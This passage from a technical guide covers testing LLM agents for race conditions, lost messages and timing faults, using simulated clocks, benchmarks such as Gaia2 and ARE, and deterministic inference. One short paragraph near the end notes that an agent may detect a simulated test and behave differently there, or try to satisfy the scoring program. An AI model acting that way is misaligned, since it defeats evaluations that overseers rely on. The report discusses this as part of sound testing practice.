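The other defence runs the model on all six orders and accepts a decision only if at least four of the six answers agree. In 10 trials per task, the program again never accepted A with GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude. It accepted A with DeepSeek in one shipping trial and no backup trials, and with Gemini in every backup trial. Claude's answers split evenly between A and B in all 10 backup trials, so the program never reached a decision in that task.

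Gemini's shipping results show why a barrier is only a partial remedy. With the barrier, Gemini chose A in every run, but when the results from all six orders were put to a vote, another candidate won eight trials and the other two ended without a decision. The barrier stops an attacker from choosing the order, but the decision still depends on the order the programmer fixed. Voting across all orders reveals this dependence but takes many more runs. With five responses, one decision would require 120 runs. A barrier also needs a time limit in case a response never arrives, so timing matters again.

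### Races in the software around the model

The screening test feeds stored responses to the model, so it can't detect races between programs that act on shared records. Testers have to look for these races in the records themselves.

LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, has a component called ToolNode that runs all the tool calls from one model turn at the same time. It waits for every call to finish and returns the results in the order of the calls, but each call takes effect whenever it finishes. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, tested this with five tools that create a database, update its structure, load data, build a search index and switch on live traffic. The prompt described the task without asking for parallel calls.

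The models issued several calls at once in 33 turns, and the effects occurred in the wrong order in 24 of them. GPT-4o mini accounted for 30 of these turns and 22 of the reorderings. Its calls took effect out of order in all 18 turns in which it issued all five together. Llama 3.2 accounted for the other three turns and two reorderings. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued one call at a time and never had the problem. When the fastest call finished first, the test program sent live traffic to a database that did not exist yet.

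ToolNode and the models' sequences of calls were real, but Khan simulated the tools' effects and imposed their delays. No reordering occurred when the delays were equal. The 24 cases therefore prove that the fault exists, but they cannot be used to estimate how often it happens in real use. The transcript listed the results in the correct order in all 33 turns, so anyone who checked only the transcript would have missed every case. Running the calls one after another removed all the reorderings, but each call then had to wait for the previous one to finish.

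An issue filed in May 2026 against deer-flow, ByteDance's agent application, describes a to-do list that is visible while the agent works and disappears when the run ends. The list is lost because a later step writes an update with an empty to-do field, and LangGraph by default keeps only the last value written. Khan reproduced the loss, then prevented it with the project's own code for merging updates. That repair clashed with another component that defines the same field differently, and undoing the repair brought the bug back. Reproducing the bug requires no particular timing, so an ordinary scripted test that checks the final list would catch it.

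Simultaneous writes are harder to catch that way. Khan also had four agents add their next steps to a shared memory block in Letta, a system that gives agents long-term memory. Over six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions vanished without an error, so an average of one of the four survived each round. In a separate experiment reported in *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026), four agents wrote to one shared key, and silent overwrites occurred in all 20 trials.

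These tests put agents in situations where conflicts were likely. Khan also searched 600 existing records of multi-agent runs for cases where an agent acted on a value that another agent had since changed, and found none. However, few of those runs involved the shared, changeable records needed for such a conflict, and another 642 run records were in formats the search could not read. The result therefore offers little reassurance to a team whose agents do share records.

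An outdated value doesn't always change what an agent does, and a variant of the screening test can check whether it does. Khan replaced only the outdated value in the agent's context with the current one and checked whether the decision changed. In a controlled task of assigning priorities, it changed in 150 of 200 cases. In recorded runs, where the outdated value was an empty field, the effect depended on the agent's job. The decision changed in all 43 cases for a reviewer, 18 of 33 for an engineer, and none of 100 for an editor who wrote new text without relying on the field. For the refund agent, the same test would compare its decision when the order record shows a credit with its decision when the record doesn't.

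### Conflicts between agents running at the same time

Two agents can also spoil each other's work without writing to the same record. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines managed by software that deploys and runs applications. Agent A had to repair every service running a faulty version of its software. Agent B had to prepare a trial copy of one of these services for the next release.

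A first listed the services and found three to repair. At 4.5 seconds B read which version its service was running, and at 6.1 seconds it created a copy with that faulty version. A repaired the three services at 8.2 seconds, but the copy was not on its list. Both agents reported success, and the faulty copy would have received live traffic at the next release. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have ended up with the correct version.

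Lyu and colleagues argue that a stronger model would not have acted differently, because each step was correct when the agent took it. This claim seems too strong, because A's final check listed the new copy and A decided it was outside the task. A more careful agent might have checked which version the copy was running.

Lyu and colleagues tested agents on ten pairs of tasks built to conflict, so the results don't show how often agents conflict in practice. Uncoordinated agents reached an acceptable result in 13% of trials. The researchers' system notifies an agent when something it has read changes, and the agent decides what to repair. The system failed in 5 of 100 trials, each time because the agent misjudged whether the change mattered. In the Kubernetes case, it took 32.8 seconds, while running the agents one after the other took 50.2 seconds.

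Agents that share no records may still compete for the same model service. In *HIVEMIND*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) report running 11 Claude Code agents at once on 15 April 2026, through a single network proxy and one access key. Three agents failed after using about 45,000 tokens each, two from reset connections and one from a server error. The researchers say that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures, but they don't report testing this.

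Most of their later experiments used a simulated model service. In the simulated incident, 73% of uncoordinated agents failed, compared with 27% in the real one, so the simulation was probably harsher than the original conditions. Their scheduling program lowered the failure rate to 18% in one set of results and to zero in another, but that is a difference of only two agents out of 11 and may be noise. The clearest result came from switching off automatic retries, after which seven agents failed. Those retries repeat requests to the model, which is safer than repeating a payment.

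### How the position of a lost message matters

The screening test can also keep the fault fixed and change when it occurs. *When Messages Go Wrong*, from October 2026, compared the effects of losing one message at three points in a team of agents: the request to a worker agent, the observation returned by a tool, and the handover of the worker's evidence to the agent that checks or decides. The comparison included only tasks the team could solve when no message was lost.

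The tests used three arrangements. In the sequential one, work passes along a single chain. In the hierarchical one, a supervisor delegates to the worker and receives the evidence back. The flat arrangement adds a second path to the sequential chain, which carries the worker's evidence directly to the deciding agent. On website administration tasks, the success rates across three models were:

| Arrangement | Request lost | Observation lost | Evidence handover lost |
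|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 56.2–90.7% | 35.4–75.9% | 0% |
| Hierarchical | 55.1–94.6% | 34.7–75.0% | 0% |
| Flat | 55.1–87.0% | 34.7–78.6% | 94.4–100% |

The execution records explain much of the difference. In 110 runs of the sequential and hierarchical arrangements with DeepSeek V4 Flash, the agents lost an observation while they were still using tools. In 82 of these runs, a later tool response supplied another table of data, and 74 of the 82 succeeded. The other 28 received no further table, and all of them failed. The agents had stopped using tools by the time of the evidence handover, so only the flat arrangement's second path could save the task.

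On discussion-forum, programming and office tasks, by contrast, no run succeeded after a lost request or observation, and the records contain no later attempt to get the missing information. The extra path also helped less in online shopping, where the flat arrangement succeeded in 0% to 53.3% of runs after a lost handover, depending on the model.

A tester can therefore choose which positions to test first, before running anything, by checking whether the agent could get the lost information later. The refund agent can recover from losing the order record at A1 by reading the order again before paying. But if it loses the payment confirmation at A3, none of its remaining steps checks the payment record, so A3 is the better place to start.

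## Building a test environment with a controlled clock

The screening test can't produce a double payment, because nothing changes the records while the agent is working. To search for such failures, the tester needs a simulated shop with a clock they can control.

### How a discrete-event simulation works

The standard technique is discrete-event simulation, in which time advances only when something happens. Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues (2026), in *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation*, contrast it with discrete-time simulation, which moves the clock forward in steps, typically of constant length, and re-evaluates the state after each one. A discrete-event simulation has four parts:

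- a queue of future events, sorted by time
- a clock, which jumps to the time of the next event
- a handler for each kind of event, which changes the state and may add new events to the queue
- a log of every event, with its time and its effect

The program takes the earliest event from the queue, sets the clock to that event's time, runs the handler and writes to the log. It repeats this until the queue is empty.

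For the refund agent, suppose each model call takes 1.5 seconds of simulated time, an approval or a payment takes 0.5 seconds, and everything else is immediate. The tester starts with three events in the queue: the refund request at 0 seconds, the second agent's credit (E2) at 4 seconds and the customer's withdrawal (E1) at 20 seconds.

| Clock (s) | Event | Change to the state | Events added to the queue |
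|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The refund request reaches the agent | The episode starts | A1 at 1.5 |
| 1.5 | A1: the agent reads the order | None; the order shows no refund | A2 at 3.5 |
| 3.5 | A2: the agent obtains approval | The approval is valid for 15 minutes | A3 at 5.5, E3 at 903.5 |
| 4 | E2: the second agent credits the order | One refund | None |
| 5.5 | A3: the payment takes effect | Two refunds | A4 at 7 |
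| 7 | A4: the agent confirms the refund | The episode ends | Failure check at 3,607 |
| 20 | E1: the customer withdraws the request | The shop logs the withdrawal | None |
| 903.5 | E3: the approval expires | The approval is no longer valid | None |
| 3,607 | Failure check, one hour after the episode | None; the check finds two refunds | None |

The tester can't queue the agent's steps in advance, because nobody knows what the model will do. At 1.5 seconds of simulated time, the simulator passes the order record to the model, waits for its real reply, and then schedules the approval. The run covers an hour of simulated time but takes little longer than the model calls.

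### How much time a model call should cost

A simulator can treat most steps of a conventional program as instantaneous. A language model may need seconds or minutes to reply, and a real shop carries on in the meantime. The tester therefore has to decide how much simulated time each call costs, and that decision alone can change the result. In the next table, E2 always occurs at 4 seconds and only the charge per model call differs:

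| Charge per call | A1 | A3 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 s | 1 s | The second agent's software finds the payment and adds no credit |
| 1.5 s | 1.5 s | 5.5 s | Double payment |
| 6 s | 6 s | 19 s | The first agent reads an order that already shows a credit, and should stop |

The time charged per call also affects how often the failure occurs. If E2 happens at a random moment of the day, its chance of falling between A1 and A3 is 1 in 86,400 with no time charged, 1 in 21,600 with 1.5 seconds per call, and about 1 in 6,600 with 6 seconds per call.

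If the model's thinking takes no simulated time, the clock is in effect frozen while it thinks. Meta's AI lab points out in *ARE* (2025) that two well-known agent benchmarks, τ-bench and SWE-bench, pause the environment while the agent works. A frozen clock mostly hides failures, but it can also create them. For example, if E2 occurs at 0.7 seconds and thinking takes no simulated time, E2 falls between the reading and the payment. If thinking takes 1.5 seconds, E2 comes before the reading, so the agent can see the credit.

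Another option is to draw each call's duration from a distribution fitted to logged response times. Baiardi and colleagues also draw delays at random for their rule-based agents, but they assume exponential distributions for deliberating and acting instead of fitting them to logs. This approach is weaker for language models because a randomly drawn delay doesn't depend on what the model wrote. If the agent thinks longest when an order record is confusing, independent draws will too rarely combine a confusing record with a long delay, which may be the dangerous combination. They will also give trivial steps long delays, causing timeouts that would hardly ever occur in practice.

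The clock can count time in tokens, the units in which a model produces text, so that longer replies take more simulated time. Hooper, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Interaction Agents*, built such a clock to train agents that keep working while a user is still speaking. They convert the delays of user messages and tool responses into tokens at an assumed generation speed. The model may write until the next event is due, and the clock advances by the number of tokens it wrote. If an event comes due mid-reply, the program interrupts the model and inserts the new information.

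At an assumed speed of 50 tokens per second, a reply of 75 tokens takes 1.5 seconds and one of 300 tokens takes 6. The same reply always takes the same time, which makes runs easier to repeat. But a constant speed leaves out time spent waiting for a busy model service, so failures that happen only when the service is slow won't appear. If the assumed speed is too low, the agent will miss deadlines in the simulation that it would meet in real use.

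The remaining option is to let the simulated clock run in real time while the agent is busy. *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from Apple that runs the clock this way and jumps to the next event as soon as the agent and any background jobs are idle. In 100 runs of a simulated office assignment lasting 40 calendar days, the median run took 5.9 hours. Programs that the agent starts also get the simulated time, because SCLATE intercepts their requests to the system clock. The agent's own events, such as scheduled jobs, restarts and the saving of its memory, go into the same queue as the test's events. This covers scheduled jobs and restarts, two entries in the working list that the published fault lists mostly leave out.

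Jung and colleagues compared SCLATE with the software of Gaia2, a Meta benchmark whose events can arrive while the agent is working. They ran the same agent on 50 scenarios, seven times on each system. Events arrived in the same order on both, within 0.9 seconds of their scheduled time at the median and 2 seconds at most. That is accurate enough for most office tasks, but not for every race. If E2 is due at 4 seconds but arrives 2 seconds late, it comes after the payment at 5.5 seconds, and the failure doesn't occur.

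If the clock runs in real time, the speed of the model service affects the test. The same scenario can produce a different ordering on a slow day, and Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their Gaia2 scores partly reflect latency. By contrast, their rule for simultaneous events in SCLATE always produces the same order, because it breaks ties by the name of the event's source. The tester has to swap tied events deliberately to see the other order.

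To find failures, testers should probably set the simulated duration of each model call themselves and run each scenario with a fast, a typical and a slow value from the logs. To estimate how often failures occur, they should use durations that follow the measured response times, including how those times vary with reply length and during outages.

### Event times and dependencies in ARE

Meta built Gaia2 on a platform called Agents Research Environments (ARE). ARE treats everything that happens, including the agent's tool calls, as an event and logs it. Simulated time normally passes while the model generates its reply. When the agent calls a tool for waiting, ARE instead jumps from event to event, so scenarios that would last hours can finish in minutes.

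A scenario's author can schedule an event at an absolute time, such as 20 seconds after the start, or at a time relative to another event. The events form a directed acyclic graph (arrows with no loops), in which an event can occur only after all the events that point to it. ARE also has conditional events, which occur once a condition is met, and validation events, which end the run if the agent misses a milestone. For example, one validation event in *ARE* ends the run if the agent has not booked a ride within 30 seconds of the user's request.

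Relative times avoid much of the difficulty of deciding how far to advance the clock for each model call. If a tester schedules E2 for one second after A1, E2 will fall in the gap before the payment whether the model takes 1.5 or 6 seconds per call. But every arrow in the graph removes orderings. Once E2 depends on A1, the 42 orderings in which the second agent acts first can no longer occur, so the tester needs another version of the scenario without that arrow.

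The agent also may not learn of an event when it happens. ARE notifies the agent according to a policy with three preset levels. The lowest covers only messages from the user, the middle one adds emails, messages and calendar events, and the highest covers everything. In Meta's standard agent program, notifications enter the model's context only at the start of a step. Suppose the customer withdraws at 4 seconds instead of 20. The model call that leads to the payment started at 3.5 seconds, so the agent pays at 5.5 seconds without having seen the withdrawal.

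Real agent programs have similar delays. In one Gaia2 scenario that Jung and colleagues traced, four events occurred within 1.2 seconds. The first started Claude Code on a new turn, and the other three waited in its input queue for about seven seconds until a tool call returned. Across all the Gaia2 runs they counted with Claude Code, 36% of notifications arrived during a turn. The log should therefore record both when an event happened and when the model first received it.

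### How Gaia2 scores time-sensitive tasks

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews et al., 2026) describes 1,120 scenarios on a simulated smartphone with 12 apps and 101 tools. People wrote 800 of them, 160 for each of five abilities: carrying out instructions, searching, handling ambiguity, adapting to changes and acting on time. The other 320 repeat 160 of these scenarios twice, once with faulty tools and distracting events and once with other agents in place of the apps.

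A typical timed task asks the agent to message the user's colleagues about who should order a cab, and to order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes. The scoring program compares every action that changes something with a reference solution, and checks four things:

- The agent used the right tools the right number of times, with the right details.
- Actions that depend on one another came in the right order.
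- Timed actions fell within a tolerance window around the correct moment.
- No required action is missing.

Counting the actions means a second payment fails the run, whereas a test that looks only for a correct booking would miss it. The agent can read a record any number of times without penalty. The scoring program matched the human labels on 98% of 450 runs, compared with 72% for a language model judging alone.

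In the original results, raising GPT-5's reasoning setting from minimal to low to high increased its score for carrying out instructions from 31.9% to 52.7% to 69.2%, but lowered its score on timed tasks from 5.2% to 2.3% to zero. Froger and colleagues then reran the timed tasks without counting the time the models spent thinking. GPT-5's score on the high setting rose from zero to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. A test that stops the clock while models think would therefore have ranked GPT-5 on high ahead of Claude on timed tasks, even though it completed none of them with the clock running. Slowness was only part of the problem, since both models still failed most timed tasks when thinking time didn't count.

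For these experiments, Froger and colleagues paused the simulation during each reply and resumed it with a matching time offset, so that outages and rate limits at the model service would not distort the results. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but anyone testing how an agent copes with an outage has to add the outage to the simulation as an event.

In October 2026, Jung and colleagues published results for newer models on all 800 core scenarios, using three agent programs: Claude Code, Codex and Hermes. The scores on the 160 timed tasks were:

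| Model | Claude Code | Hermes | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.4% | 13.8% | 10.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 28.1% | 29.4% | 13.8% |
| GLM-5.3F | 27.5% | 28.8% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek-Flash-Vision | 22.5% | 27.5% | 34.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 20.0% | 28.1% | 25.6% |

With 160 tasks, chance can move a score by several points, so most differences within a row mean little. Sonnet 5's drop under Codex is too large to attribute to chance, which suggests that the program around the model, or the speed of the connection between them, matters as much as the model. Sonnet 5 with Claude Code had the highest average over all five abilities, at 62.8%. Every combination of model and program scored low on timed tasks and on tasks that require adapting to changes, with best scores of 34.4% and 37.5% respectively.

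The newer scores are not directly comparable with the original ones, partly because the grading changed. Jung and colleagues found that Gaia2's software grades each turn at the agent's first message to the user and ends the run if the turn fails, so an agent that reports progress before finishing fails. With Hermes, every timed run failed under this rule, even when the agent went on to do the task on time. Jung and colleagues removed the early stop and graded complete runs instead. GPT-5's zero in the original results probably has a different cause, because removing the thinking time was enough to raise the score.

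### The size of an indivisible step

A simulator runs each handler from start to finish, so no other event can occur during that handler. If the tester puts several steps into one handler, the simulator cannot produce orderings in which another event occurs between those steps.

Baiardi and colleagues studied this with belief-desire-intention agents, conventional programs that hold explicit beliefs and goals and choose among plans written by their developers. Each agent repeats a loop of sensing, deliberating and acting. The simulator can treat any of four things as one step:

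- a full loop by every agent in the system
- a full loop by one agent
- one phase of one agent's loop
- a single internal event, such as a change to one belief

With the largest step, all agents run in lockstep. When the step is one agent's full loop, the agents can act in any order, but nothing can change between when an agent senses and when it acts. Splitting the loop into phases allows such changes. Splitting it further makes no difference to an outside observer, so the phases are a natural place to stop.

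The researchers simulated 16 drones that had to keep a circle around a moving leader, with 100 runs per configuration. They deliberately wrote a program that depended on close synchronization. When every drone ran one loop per second at a steady rate, the formation held with either of the two larger simulation time steps. With separate phases and realistic delays between them, the errors were much larger, and the drones coped only at two loops per second. Running the same program as parallel threads on a desktop computer also produced errors that never settled, which supports the finer simulation. The experiment shows that coarse time steps can hide a fault, but because no real drones flew, it doesn't show how large the errors would be in the air.

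The refund agent runs the same kind of loop, in which it receives a response, the model decides, and the program makes a tool call. If each full loop is one step, the double payment can still occur because the reading and the payment happen in different loops, but the unseen withdrawal cannot, because the customer can no longer write while the model is deciding. Running the whole refund as one step would hide both failures, and E2 would always fall harmlessly before or after it.

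The original count of 84 failing orderings out of 210 assumed that the second agent checks the order and credits it in one indivisible step. If the check and the credit are separate events, there are 8!/(4! × 2!) = 840 orderings. A double payment occurs whenever the first agent reads the order before the credit and the second agent checks it before the payment. This happens in 616 orderings, which raises the share that fail from 40% to 73%. A tester should therefore split every step that reads a shared record and later writes to it, unless the real database guarantees that nothing can happen between the read and the write.

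### Controlled simulation in databases

Database developers have gone furthest in controlling time in tests, using a method called deterministic simulation testing. It runs the real program in a simulator that controls everything that could differ between two runs. Polar Signals, which makes software for measuring program performance, described its version at the developer conference FOSDEM in 2026 and credited FoundationDB with making the approach popular. FoundationDB's developers wrote their database in a purpose-built C++ framework, along with a simulator that could produce failures. Some of them later built a system that runs unmodified programs on a controlled virtual machine, so developers no longer have to design their software around the simulator.

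Polar Signals could not afford that system and designed its own database for simulation from the start. It controls four sources of variation:

- Order: the test runs on a single thread, and a central queue holds every message between components.
- Time: no component reads the system clock. The simulator tells each one what time it is, and can move the next moment five years ahead.
- Randomness: every random choice comes from a generator with a known seed, including hidden ones such as the order in which a program goes through a table in memory.
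- Failures: the simulator can drop or reorder messages and restart a component so that it loses its state.

The queue replaces the network, and a small program replaces the remote storage service. This program can fail on request, for example by saving data and then losing the acknowledgement, which is the failure that makes an agent pay twice. Each test starts from a random seed and a queue of 64 actions, which can grow to hundreds of events. Throughout the run, the test checks rules that must always hold. The company runs the same seed several times and compares the resulting events to check that nothing in the run is outside its control.

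Polar Signals reported finding duplicated data, lost data, half-completed writes and crashes this way, but gave no counts, so we can't tell from the talk how the method compares with ordinary testing. Polar Signals also warned that the approach requires developers to think about their whole system differently.

When testing an agent, the tester can control the shop's database, payment service and customers in the same way, provided that the agent's program takes its time and random numbers from the simulator. SCLATE can supply the time without changes to the agent by intercepting its clock requests. The seed does not control variation in the answers of the model itself, which usually runs on someone else's computers and may answer differently each time.

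### How realistic the simulated world has to be

A simulated tool is simpler than the service it replaces and may leave out the behaviour that causes accidents. ARE's apps store their data in memory, including contacts, emails and appointments generated by Meta's language model Llama 3.3. A payment tool built this way moves the money immediately and always returns a response, unless the tester adds a failure such as losing the response after the payment goes through.

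Gaia2 gives a rough measure of how much an agent's score depends on a clean test environment. GPT-5 on its high setting averaged 48.2% over the five core abilities and 35.4% on the scenarios with random tool failures, changed tool interfaces and irrelevant events. Claude 4 Sonnet went from 37.6% to 27.7%. The noisy scenarios come from a subset that may be easier or harder than the whole, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. A tester can check a simulated tool by sending the same requests, including repeated and interrupted ones, to it and to a test copy of the real service, then comparing the answers and the resulting records. ARE can also connect to real services through MCP.

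Using a language model to imitate a tool saves the work of programming it, but a race depends on exactly what a record contained at each moment. A model imitating the order database might omit a credit or add one that was never issued, which could hide a double payment or make one appear where none happened. A Gaia2 experiment gives some idea of how much the model behind an interface matters, although its apps were still ordinary software. The main agent had to send its requests to other agents that operated the apps. It succeeded in 8.5% of scenarios when Llama 4 Maverick filled both roles and in 29.3% when Claude 4 Sonnet did, with mixed pairs in between.

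It is safer to keep records, permissions and payments in conventional code and use a language model only to write the customer's messages. The simulator should also assign each message a time. Otherwise, the seconds the model takes to write a complaint are added to the shop's clock.

A capable agent may also notice that the shop isn't real, and then take more care than it would with actual customers or look for ways to satisfy the scoring program. An agent can sometimes detect a test by checking the clock. Before SCLATE, the 40-day office assignment simulated time only through dates in the prompt, so an agent that checked the system clock or a file's modification time could find a different date. SCLATE shows the simulated date in all of these places, although its method works only for programs that load the system's time functions when they start. SCLATE also runs the agent under a separate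 user account that can't read the answers or the grading rules.

Removing such clues makes a test harder to recognize, but an agent may still behave differently in it. A direct check is to compare simulated episodes with logs of real ones for behavior that affects the failure, such as how often the agent rereads an order before paying. If it rereads the order in 60% of simulated refunds and 20% of real ones, the simulation will underestimate double payments, even with an accurate clock.

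## Making an agent's run repeatable

An agent can act differently each time it runs, even in a simulated shop where the tester controls the clock, the records and the customers. A double payment that appears in one run may not reappear in the next ten, although the timing of every external event is the same in each run. How closely the tester can repeat a run depends on what causes the variation.

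### Five sources of variation

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and the program running the model converts the scores into probabilities and normally picks a token at random according to them. The temperature setting controls how strongly the choice favours likely tokens. At zero, the program always picks the token with the highest score. Fixing the random number generator's seed keeps the choice random but makes the generator produce the same numbers in each run.

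Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, stress that this random choice is only one of several places where variation enters an agent's run. Five sources matter for the refund agent:

| Source of variation | Effect of a fixed seed | Effect of temperature zero | Better remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | Repeats the choice if the probabilities are the same | Removes the randomness | None needed |
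| Rounding that depends on the server's other requests | None | None, so the top token can still change | Software that always adds in the same order |
| Unannounced model updates | None | None | A fixed model version and regular reference runs |
| Tools whose answers change | None | None | Simulated tools or stored answers |
| Simultaneous calls in the agent's program | None | None | A simulator that decides which call finishes first |

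Temperature zero also changes the agent under test. If the shop's agent normally runs at temperature 1 and pays despite a visible credit in 2% of episodes, it may never do so at temperature zero. Using a seed avoids this because different seeds still produce the full range of behaviour. Some models, such as OpenAI's o1, have no temperature setting (Yagubyan, 2026, *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*).

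Model updates are the hardest source of variation to notice, since a provider can change what runs under the same model name. The tester should record any version identifier that comes with each reply and repeat a small set of reference runs at the start and end of a long test series. If outcome rates differ between the two sets by more than chance would explain, the tester shouldn't pool the results.

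### Why the order of addition matters

Each score comes from very long sums, and computers round after every addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds seven values of 0.4 to 100, one at a time. The first addition gives 100.4, which the computer rounds to 100. The same happens at every later step, so the total stays at 100.

Now suppose two processor cores each take half of the list. The core with the 100 still gets 100, but the other adds four values of 0.4 and gets 1.6. Together they make 101.6, which rounds to 102. The exact answer is 102.8.

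Suppose this sum is the score of a token that starts a payment, and a token that starts a question to a supervisor scores 101. The agent then asks the supervisor in the first case and pays in the second. In a real model, the rounding differences are usually tiny, so the chosen token changes only when the top two scores are almost equal.

Servers process requests from many users in batches. Each core can do whole sums by itself when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the server splits long sums across cores. The order of addition can therefore change with the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the service at the time.

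Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, identifies this as the main reason the same request gets different answers at temperature zero. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data gives exactly the same result each time, even on a highly parallel processor. This counts against the common explanation that the answers differ because parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order.

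### The cost of identical output

To measure the effect, the company asked Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

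The company then replaced the calculations that depended on batch size with versions that always add numbers in the same order. This technique, batch-invariant inference, made all 1,000 answers identical. A separate speed test used a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on one graphics processor (GPU). Generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

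SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running language models, added a deterministic mode based on this work. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), sets of 50 trials produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and only one in deterministic mode. The mode caused an average slowdown of 34% with the two faster of SGLang's three attention programs. SGLang also accepts a seed for each request, so users can repeat outputs at temperatures above zero. At its launch in September 2025, the mode did not support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, or models split across more than two GPUs.

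Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, took a different approach: they let the server calculate in its usual fast way and then correct the tokens that came out differently. Their system works as follows:

1. The server generates a few dozen tokens normally, in whatever batch is available.
2. A checking step runs the same tokens through the model again, always in a group of the same size, so that the order of addition is fixed.
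3. The server keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, adds the checking step's own next token and discards the rest.
4. It replaces the model's stored intermediate results with those from the checking step and continues from there.

This works because mismatches are rare. When Gond and colleagues compared outputs with and without batching, hundreds of tokens typically matched before the first difference. After that, the texts diverged almost at once, because each token depends on all the earlier ones.

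LLM-42's speed advantage over SGLang's deterministic mode is largest when few requests need to be repeatable. With 11 requests running together, the server produced 931 tokens per second in normal mode. When one of the 11 needed repeatable output, SGLang's deterministic mode slowed all of them, reducing the total to about 415 tokens per second, compared with 911 for LLM-42. When every request had to be repeatable, as may be the case on a server used only for tests, LLM-42 was still faster on seven of eight workloads and 6% slower on the other. These results come from one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, so the relative speeds may differ for the larger models that most agents use.

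Gond and colleagues report that vLLM, another popular program for running models, has adopted batch-invariant inference. Even then, a run is repeatable only if the setup stays the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the GPUs can significantly change a model's responses. A tester who wants to reproduce a run months later therefore has to keep the same software versions and type of hardware, as well as the same seed.

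The options are weaker for hosted models, where the provider runs the server. Hydari and Iqbal wrote in July 2026 that a seed usually can't remove variation caused by the server in such services. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, October 2026) still treats varying output as normal, even with settings meant to prevent it. A simple check is to send the same request 50 times at temperature zero, at busy and quiet hours, and count the different replies.

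### How consistently agents use tools

Differences in an agent's wording matter less than differences in its actions. Yagubyan ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting (1,140 runs). The simulated tools always returned the same response to the same request, and the models ran at temperature 1.

One measure counted how many changes would turn the sequence of tools used in one run into the sequence used in another. If the refund agent skips approval in one run, for example, the two sequences differ by one step in four and have a similarity of 0.75. The average similarity was 0.87, ranging from 0.71 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.92 for GPT-4.1 mini. A second measure, the overlap between the details the agent passed to the tools at each step, averaged only 0.69, and 0.52 for deliberately vague tasks.

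Conditions with consistent tool sequences had a 90% success rate, compared with 61% for the rest. Consistency in the details of the tool calls showed no significant link with success, and Yagubyan concludes that variation in them is harmless. This may be true of search terms and the wording of messages, but an agent that varies the amount of a refund has a serious fault.

Yagubyan also found that 60% of first differences between runs appeared in the first two steps, and recommended monitoring those steps. But even the hard tasks needed only three tool calls on average, so runs had few later steps in which to diverge.

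The evidence from longer tasks and newer models is less reassuring. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on 82 engineering tasks, using four ways of handling failed attempts. With the basic method, GPT-5.4 averaged 50 model and tool calls per task, and GPT-5.4 mini averaged 72. The study ran each of the 656 combinations of task, model and method three times at temperature zero. In 74.7% of the combinations, all three runs succeeded or all three failed, so any two runs of the same combination ended differently about 17% of the time. This figure reflects every source of variation, including differences in what the tools returned.

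### Three levels of repeatability

In practice, a tester can aim for one of three levels:

- **Identical output.** The same inputs and seed produce the same tokens. This requires a model on the tester's own server, deterministic software, fixed versions and a simulated environment.
- **Replay from a record.** The test program returns stored model and tool outputs in place of new ones. It works with any model, including one that the provider has since withdrawn, but only reproduces what already happened.
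- **Repetition in distribution.** Individual runs differ, but the share of runs with each outcome stays the same apart from chance. This is usually the best that a tester can expect from new runs with a hosted model.

Even when an agent's runs repeat in distribution, the number of failures can vary widely from one set of runs to the next. If 20 of 200 episodes end in a double payment, a second set of 200 could easily have between 9 and 31, even though nothing has changed. A count of 12 after a repair is therefore no evidence that the repair worked.

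The tester also has to decide which differences count. Mandl and colleagues compare only the properties that later steps use, arguing that checking whether two outputs are identical is the wrong starting point. For the refund agent, these properties could be the number of payments, their amounts, and whether each took effect before the approval expired.

### Recording a run and returning to an earlier step

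Zhuang and colleagues built AgentRewind to help agents recover from mistakes by returning to an earlier point in a task. Testers can use the same mechanism to replay an episode, or to branch it by continuing live from a chosen step in several different ways.

AgentRewind writes one record for every model call and every tool call. For a model call, the record contains the full messages, the settings, the descriptions of the available tools and the reply. For a tool call, it contains the tool's name, its inputs, the result and any error. Each record also includes how long the call took and identifies two snapshots of the agent's working files, one from before the call and one from after.

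To return to an earlier step, AgentRewind does the following:

1. It stops the run and saves a note of which record to return to.
2. It restarts as a new process, so nothing from the abandoned attempt remains in memory.
3. It restores the working files from the snapshot, which removes files created since then, reverses changes and brings back deleted files.
4. It rebuilds the agent's history from the records. Where the original run called the model or a tool, AgentRewind returns the stored result without making the call, so it doesn't repeat any side effects.
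5. At the chosen step, it sends the recorded messages to the model and gets a new reply. Everything after that runs live.

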